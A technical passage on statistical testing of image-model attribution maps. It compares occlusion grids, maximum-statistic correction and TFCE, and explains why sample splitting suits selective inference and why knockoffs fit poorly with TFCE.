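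Smaller regions require more replacements. With 400 inputs and a 7 by 7 grid, the analyst needs 19,600 replacements, which is manageable. Replacing every pixel of a 224 by 224 image would need 20 million, and most would have almost no effect because the surrounding pixels predict the missing one. However, the ordinary maximum-statistic correction may suit a grid of only 49 regions better than TFCE, as with the cells of a Grad-CAM map. TFCE would be more useful on finer grids and in three-dimensional scans.

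Selective inference would be harder to combine with TFCE, because the analyst would have to find every dataset that produces the same significant cluster. With many inputs, it is simpler to run TFCE on half of them, then measure the average attribution within the resulting region in the other half. This gives an ordinary p-value and an unbiased estimate of the effect's size, but leaves a smaller sample for each step.

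Knockoffs are the least suitable of these tests to combine with TFCE. They require the difference at a site without an effect to be equally likely to be positive or negative, regardless of the differences at other sites. Applying TFCE to a map of these differences would raise positive scores next to a real effect more than negative ones, so the negative scores could no longer be used to estimate how many of the positive ones are false.
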